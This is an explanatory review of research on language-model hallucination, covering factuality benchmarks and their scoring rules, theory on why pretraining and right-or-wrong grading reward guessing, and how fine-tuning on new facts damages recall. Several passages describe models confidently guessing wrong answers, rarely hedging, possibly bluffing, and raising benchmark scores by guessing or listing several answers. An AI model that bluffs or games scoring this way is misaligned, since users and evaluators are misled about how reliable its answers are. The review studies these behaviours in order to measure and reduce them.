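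To run the test, a researcher gives each question to a model that has no web search. A second model, the grader, compares the response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader marks a wrong answer incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, if only one footballer scored and the model names him but adds that a teammate may have scored too, the answer is incorrect.

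Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the SimpleQA benchmark to create *SimpleQA Verified*. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all its answers were dates. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and kinds of answer, and dropped questions whose sources disagreed or that relied on websites whose owners restrict AI companies' use of their pages. This left 1,000 questions.

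Cleaning made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues removed questions that all the leading models could answer. That last step alone lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6. Absolute scores on such a test therefore depend partly on the designers' choices. Comparing two models is more reliable, although a test can still be harder for the models its designers used to select the questions.

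A wrong answer on SimpleQA also leaves the cause open, which is why Calderon and colleagues built a separate benchmark, WikiProfile.

### Scoring answers and abstentions

Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 40% | 35% |
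| Error rate among attempts | 60% | 30% |
| Right minus wrong | −20 | +20 |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 40% | 47% |
| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | 100% | 23% |

Model A has higher accuracy but does worse on every other measure. Accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an abstention, and critics argue that this encourages models to guess.

The F-score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of those attempted. If $c$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $t$ the share it attempts, this simplifies to

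$$F = \frac{2c}{1+t}$$

The F-score gives a little credit for abstention, but one more guess still raises the score whenever its chance of being right is above $F/2$. Model B has an F-score of 47%, so it would gain by guessing at any question where it had at least a 24% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole. Because of it, models with similar F-scores can have very different error rates. In Haas and colleagues' results on SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2, but Opus 4 answered about 16% of the questions wrongly and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 69%.

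Wei and colleagues suggest closing the loophole with an explicit penalty for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-p$. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above $p/(1+p)$, which is 50% when $p=1$ and 90% when $p=9$. Somebody still has to choose $p$, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. Model A beats Model B only if $p$ is below one ninth. That would mean a wrong answer does less than a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true in a pub quiz but is unlikely to be true when the question is about a drug dose.

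### Current scores

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and sets $p=1$. Jackson and colleagues had a program generate 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grader marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is right minus wrong:

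$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Here $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct answers, partly correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. The letter $p$ no longer stands for the penalty. The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 53% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, or about 41% of all questions.

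The hallucination rate can even mislead readers about which model to trust. Jackson and colleagues call Claude 4.5 Haiku relatively reliable because its hallucination rate was 26%, against 64% for Grok 4. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so when it did answer, it was more likely to be wrong than right, while Grok 4 was right about half the time. Haiku's abstentions are valuable if a search tool can take over, but a user who has just received an answer needs to know how often the model is wrong when it answers.

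Scores have risen a lot since then. The best index in November 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro's 13. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy, index and hallucination rate.

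| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 53% | 41% | 6% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The two newest rows look much like Models A and B. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers. Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%, but it isn't in the top three on the index, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

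A model can answer more questions correctly without improving its index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on the original test Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by nearly two points, and the index did not change. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 similarly abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

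OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the original test, just ahead of Fable 5.1's 43, according to Artificial Analysis. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, is among the leaders that Artificial Analysis names for v1.1, but their scores may not have been in yet. 24tv.ua's *Anthropic випустила нову модель Claude Fable, яка обійшла GPT-6 Astra* reports that Fable 5.2 hallucinates less than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 but gives no numbers.

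When Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, answering 55.3% of the questions correctly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives 70.2% for Mythos Preview. With web search, even the 2025 models were nearly perfect on this test, so it is useful only for measuring parametric knowledge.

A model's abstention rate depends heavily on how the model is tested. GPT-4o left 1% of SimpleQA questions unattempted when Wei and colleagues tested it, and 3% of SimpleQA Verified questions when Haas and colleagues did, but 54% of the questions that Faghih and colleagues used. Differences in the questions and the model version may explain some of this gap, but the instructions in the prompt probably matter too, and changing them can change the rate a lot.

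### Faulty graders, faulty answers and trivia

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two. To find grading problems, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each response ten times and examined the ones on which its verdict varied. Numerical answers were a frequent problem. For example, a model asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 answered 2,111,532. The reference answer was 2,111,578, and the grader marked the response incorrect.

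Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical answer, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points without any change to the model. They also told the grader to ignore extra information and to count a list of guesses as no attempt unless the model chose one as its final answer. Without the rule about lists, a model could improve its score by giving every likely answer.

The reference answers contain errors as well. OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the finished questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. On inspection, 15 were the grader's mistakes, 13 were the annotator's, and 28 were caused by faults in the questions or reference answers. For example, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty.

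A benchmark needs more accurate reference answers when the models it tests get fewer questions wrong. A 3% error rate in the reference answers hardly matters when a model gets 60% of the questions wrong, but it matters much more when a model gets 5% wrong. If 3% of AA-Omniscience's reference answers were also faulty, up to two of Gemini 4 Carbon's five percentage points of wrong answers could be due to errors in the benchmark.

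Leaked questions can also inflate scores, because a model that has seen a benchmark in training can do well on it without knowing much else. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, which suggests that leaks are not inflating the results.

The hardest fault to fix is that the questions are odd. Few people need to know how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra University's basketball team in 2017–18. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so the test also favours topics Wikipedia covers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* improves on this by starting from questions that reflect the interests of many users, and AA-Omniscience by starting from professional material. But the designers of all these tests choose difficult questions, so the error rates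 are weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. The tests are better for comparing models and seeing how they behave near the limits of their knowledge.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers. Measuring the accuracy of long answers requires a different kind of test.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

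A long answer can be mostly right, so a single mark of correct or incorrect is too crude, and researchers split the answer into small claims. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains four: her birthplace, her birth year and each of the prizes. A program rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie", then looks for evidence and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.

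Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used this method in *FActScore* to check biographies against Wikipedia, and found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of ChatGPT's claims. Their score is the share of claims with support, so a model could get 100% by writing one safe sentence. Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, added a measure of how much an answer tells the reader. If $P$ is the share of claims with support, $S$ their number and $K$ the number of facts a user would like, the score is

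$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}, \qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)$$

If a user wants 50 facts, an answer with five claims, all correct, scores 18%, while an answer with 50 claims, five of them wrong, scores 90%. The formula still gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death, and a model can raise its score by padding its answer with things everyone knows.

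The DeepMind team's program, SAFE, checks each claim with Google searches. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the program correct in 76, so human judgment is an imperfect standard too. A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true, since the program may have missed the evidence.

Checking a citation means confirming that the source exists and that it supports the claim. HalluHard, a benchmark from EPFL in Switzerland and two German institutes, includes both checks. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions in a short conversation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, on the research questions. Web search cut the rate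 of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims that the source did not support was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%. A reader who only confirms that the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

A model's measured error rate depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both numbers can be right because a response contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of fifty-claim biographies would contain at least one mistake.

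## Why training and testing encourage models to guess

Benchmarks show how often a model answers wrongly, but not why it guesses when it could say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

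Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' explanation has two parts. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Developers then judge the model by tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so later training doesn't remove the habit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the revised version of their preprint published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on four commercial models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint. They know how developers choose models, though blaming the whole field's benchmarks is also convenient for a developer.

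### Judging text and writing it

To write only true statements, a model must in effect distinguish them from false ones that sound just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues formalize this idea as a theorem.

In a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements that give people's birthdays, the valid texts form the set $\mathcal{V}$ and the errors form the set $\mathcal{E}$. The training text comes from a probability distribution $p$ that contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E})=0$. The pretrained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate is the probability that it produces an error: $\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$.

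Now imagine a quiz with one repeated question: is this text valid? Half of the texts in the quiz come from $p$, so they are valid. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. A language model can take this quiz without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Let it accept a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. The share of the quiz that it gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 relates the two rates:

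$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts above the threshold, and $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model writes texts in $\mathcal{T}$ and how often they occur in the training distribution. If the fraction and $\delta$ are both small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its mistake rate on the quiz.

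The factor of two arises because false texts carry only half of the quiz's weight. The quiz presents each false text with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but if a false text is above the threshold, and so wrongly accepted, the model writes it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Each such text therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the quiz mistakes.

The model also makes a mistake whenever it rejects a valid text below the threshold. Twice the rate of these mistakes is the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold, and the model itself generates texts from below the threshold at a rate within $\delta$ of that share. Each of these texts has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the valid ones together account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output. The other texts it generates from below the threshold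 must be false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

A single birthday can be used to check the theorem. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the true-or-false quiz wrong. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then puts the error rate at no less than $2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{364}$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%, which is much higher than its error rate on the quiz because it is choosing among 365 dates instead of two answers.

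In a talk that shares the preprint's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) sums up the theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He then adds that this can't be quite right, because a model could answer "I don't know" to everything. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so its $\delta$ is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about its errors.

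The argument therefore depends on pretraining making $\delta$ small, which there is good reason to expect. If a model wrote its high-probability texts more often than they occur in the training data, lowering all their probabilities by one common factor would improve its predictions. Training searches for such improvements and is unlikely to miss one this simple. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the expectation, although the report measured a related kind of calibration on multiple-choice questions.

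In the unusual sense of calibration used here, a small $\delta$ means that the model's output resembles its training text in one respect, not that the model expresses the right amount of confidence in its answers. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" where the training text would have given a date is more honest, but its output resembles that text less.

### Facts that appear only once

Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so reading a million of them doesn't help a model work out anyone else's.

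Alan Turing found a method that can be used to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text, using only the text itself. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to facts using the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

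The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how much is missing from the training data, and models don't necessarily get those facts wrong. A model could memorize every birthday it had seen, even once, and still make errors at this rate, because about a fifth of the birthdays that came up would be new to it. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes such a model, which remembers everything it has seen and guesses at random when it answers about anything else. Its error rate almost equals the lower bound.

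The proof uses a neat trick. Training can't depend on answers that the training data don't contain, so one can pretend that somebody draws the missing birthdays by lot after training has finished. No learning method can then do better than chance on them. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \epsilon_N - \frac{2}{m}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. The term $\epsilon_N$, equal to $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, covers bad luck in the sample. It takes about 12 percentage points off the bound for a million training examples, but only half a point for a billion, so the rule of thumb is safe only for very large collections of facts.

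### How far the theory reaches

Assuming that the training data is error-free favours the model, because real web text contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate, though they don't prove it.

The uniformly random errors in the quiz are a less harmless idealization. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also reproduce familiar misconceptions, so their wrong answers need not come from random guessing. Theorem 1 holds whatever errors a model makes, but its lower bound can be far below the real error rate. This happens when most of the false texts in the quiz are easy to reject, because a model can then do well on the quiz and still repeat a widely believed myth.

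The singleton result depends on further assumptions. One is that the right answers are random, with no pattern connecting them to the questions. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces. A model that has never read about a certain Giuseppe Rossi can still guess from his name that he was born in Italy, and will often be right, so its error rate on birthplaces could be lower than the singleton rate. The result also assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them. Users who often ask about obscure people will see more errors than it predicts.

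References are the hardest case to explain with the singleton rate. A published article usually appears many times, on its author's website and in other articles' bibliographies, so few references should be singletons. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound permits more errors than it predicts, and that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. This reply is consistent, but it means the singleton rate doesn't explain why models invent references.

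"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes letter-counting errors to poor models. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model R1, which probably had similar training data, spells out the word step by step and gets the right answer, 1, so missing facts can't be the cause of V3's error.

Miao and Kearns ran follow-up experiments on the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely agree with the theory. The theory convincingly explains how a freshly pretrained model gets arbitrary facts wrong. It doesn't predict the error rate of a finished chatbot, because post-training changes $\delta$.

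### Why a guess beats a blank

Vempala argues that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination by teaching a model to abstain whenever it doesn't know the answer. He and his co-authors argue that this hasn't happened because of the way developers score their models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under this rule, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains has none. Some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however low the model's confidence.

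Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

When the researchers stated that only correct answers would receive credit, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so the older model doesn't have more factual knowledge. By abstaining on the ordinary version of the test, GPT-5-mini had given up about 6 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 56 wrong ones. Few users would object to that trade, but it lowers the model's accuracy score.

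The team checked how common such scoring is in ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with invented details. Practice has changed a little since then. AA-Omniscience and the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 both deduct points for errors.

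Wei and colleagues suggested penalizing wrong answers, which removes the advantage of guessing. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected score of $0.6-0.4L$ if it answers and 0 if it abstains.

| Penalty $L$ | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 | answer |
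| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

A test designer can create the same incentives without negative marks by rewarding abstention. The scheme equivalent to $L=3$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for an abstention, so the model that is 60% sure scores higher on average by abstaining.

### Telling the model the rules

Penalties for errors are an old idea, and several hallucination benchmarks already use them. But a model can't determine whether 60% confidence is enough to answer unless it is given the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. They also want developers of mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to use these rubrics, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

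The researchers tested whether open rubrics would make a developer more willing to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. In this remedy, a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. In February 2026 the researchers tried this on all of SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025 or slightly earlier. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

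| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would leave it out.

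The researchers then stated the rule in each question as a reward for abstaining. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With $L=1$, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Abstaining makes no sense when there is no penalty, so at $L=0$ the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This also helped slightly, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.73, but the gain came from a second attempt and not from a remedy for hallucination.

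Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour even without the check. At $L=1$, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5, which had left about a third of the questions unanswered, raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% when instructed to give its best guess. All four models abstained more as the reward for abstaining grew, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model had a negative score without the check, so it would have done better by never answering. At $L=3$, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

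The experiment shows that models respond to a stated rule and that the choice of rule can decide whether a remedy looks like an improvement. But it doesn't show that a model with good open-rubric scores would abstain sensibly in ordinary use. People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose don't say how many points a wrong answer loses, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess when nobody states one.

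### From scoreboards to behaviour

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It proposes an indirect effect, in which developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release, and the version that guesses more has a small advantage at each choice. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the benchmarks and observing what developers did.

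The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that rewards during training affect how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. One would expect right-or-wrong rewards to have the opposite effect.

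GPT-5-mini fits poorly with the theory that testing encourages models to guess. It abstained on most of SimpleQA, yet OpenAI released it at a time when, by the company's own account, accuracy dominated the leaderboards. Benchmarks evidently don't compel developers to release models that guess.

Human ratings also put pressure on models to sound certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for reinforcement learning often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change this.

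Models rarely signal that they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged in only 24.7% of wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their hedges scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some questions left out information the model needed, such as which of several people the user meant. Of 471 attempted answers to these, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing, and 52% were wrong. We would expect this behaviour both from a model that has learned to bluff and from one that has no usable sense of when it is guessing, so hedging rates can't distinguish the two.

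### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, though many readers took their preprint as proof that it can't be eliminated. IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university guide for students, cites the preprint beside the statement that hallucinations are inevitable. The preprint gives a trivial counterexample, a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Theorem 1 implies only that such a system can't be calibrated in the sense of a small $\delta$, and developers don't have to keep $\delta$ small after pretraining.

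A separate argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a function that gives the true answer to every input. They show that every language model must have mismatches on some inputs. Taken literally, this definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. The proof therefore shows that no model can know everything, which few people dispute, but it doesn't rule out a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know.

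So hallucination is avoidable in principle, but the database program avoids it by refusing nearly every request, which makes it a weak guide to what a useful assistant can achieve. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied this tradeoff formally and proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A developer can choose how to balance these two failures.

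To abstain at the right moments, a model must also recognize what it doesn't know. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than knowing more. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little must estimate how reliable its answer is. The example is fair, but it also suggests that partial knowledge makes the judgment harder, and today's large models have partial knowledge of almost everything.

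Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, such as when a person was born if nobody recorded the date. If a test includes such questions and gives no credit for abstaining, guessing is still the best policy, even for a model with perfect recall and a search engine.

### Teaching a model new facts

Post-training can also add errors through the facts in its data. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example questions and answers, and some of those answers will be new to the model. Researchers had suspected for years that this teaches the model to make things up, since it rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for.

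In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers for each set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

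The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell in a roughly straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here accuracy is in percent, $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model had learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained a model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that the original model had always got right. When they stopped training early, before the model had learned most of the new facts, the figure was 95.6%. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also prevented most of the damage.

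Later work suggests that this effect arises because new names resemble ones the model already knows, rather than because fine-tuning teaches it to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in smaller open models, where accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model about invented places, varying only the names. Some resembled real names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million place-like names, but by at most 4 after a million codes.

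Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. For example, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. If fine-tuning had only taught the model to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have done similar harm, because both kinds of fact were equally new. Names that were part place and part code did intermediate damage. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like those of real cities.

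The same paper offers a remedy called self-distillation. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts, to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. During the rest of the training, they penalized the model whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all of the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. On a more realistic set of 15,000 instructions, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

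This is strong evidence about facts that a model once knew, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure what happens with questions the model could never answer. The older suspicion still has support for those questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes work by Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar ones. If those examples all confidently stated a fact, the model will probably do the same. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a model's old knowledge and, at the same time, encourage it to invent answers where it had no knowledge.

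Kaplan and colleagues describe the damage as forgetting, but they acknowledge that some of the lost facts may still be in the weights. Fine-tuning may have disrupted only the model's ability to retrieve those facts when asked.

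## Facts that were never stored and facts that cannot be recalled

If fine-tuning can disrupt retrieval without erasing a fact, a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights. Tests from 2026 suggest that models fail to recall some facts they have stored from material that Wikipedia covers. For years, researchers had mostly assumed that a wrong answer meant the fact was missing, at least for obscure facts.

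### Rare facts in the training text

Training text repeats a few facts constantly but mentions most only rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes this distribution as a steep power law. Researchers call the rare facts long-tail facts.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested models whose training text was public on thousands of trivia questions, and compared their accuracy with the number of relevant training documents for each question. A document was relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around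 10,000.

The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 "relevant" documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. But a retraining experiment supports the finding. The team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so removing those documents made little difference.

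Mallen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), using questions they generated from Wikidata triples. Models answered reliably from their weights only about popular subjects, and needed retrieved text for less popular ones.

Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. They also doubted that more training text would help much. Both forecasts now look too pessimistic. Nobody has built a model close to that size, yet Anthropic's Mythos Preview answered 70% of SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are mostly obscure. Models from 2022 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while K2-Horizon's first training stage alone used 15 trillion, so the amount of text probably mattered more than the trend suggested.

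### Model size and topic frequency

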